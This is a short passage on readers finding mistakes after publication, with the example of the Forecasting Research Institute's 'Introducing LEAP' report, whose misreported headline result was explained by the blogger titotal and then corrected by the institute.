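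Readers can also find mistakes after publication. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched its expert panel, misreported a headline result. The question had asked forecasters to predict how other people would answer, but the institute presented the replies as ordinary probabilities. Readers noticed the error, a blogger called titotal published a full explanation of it, and the institute revised its report and announcement.
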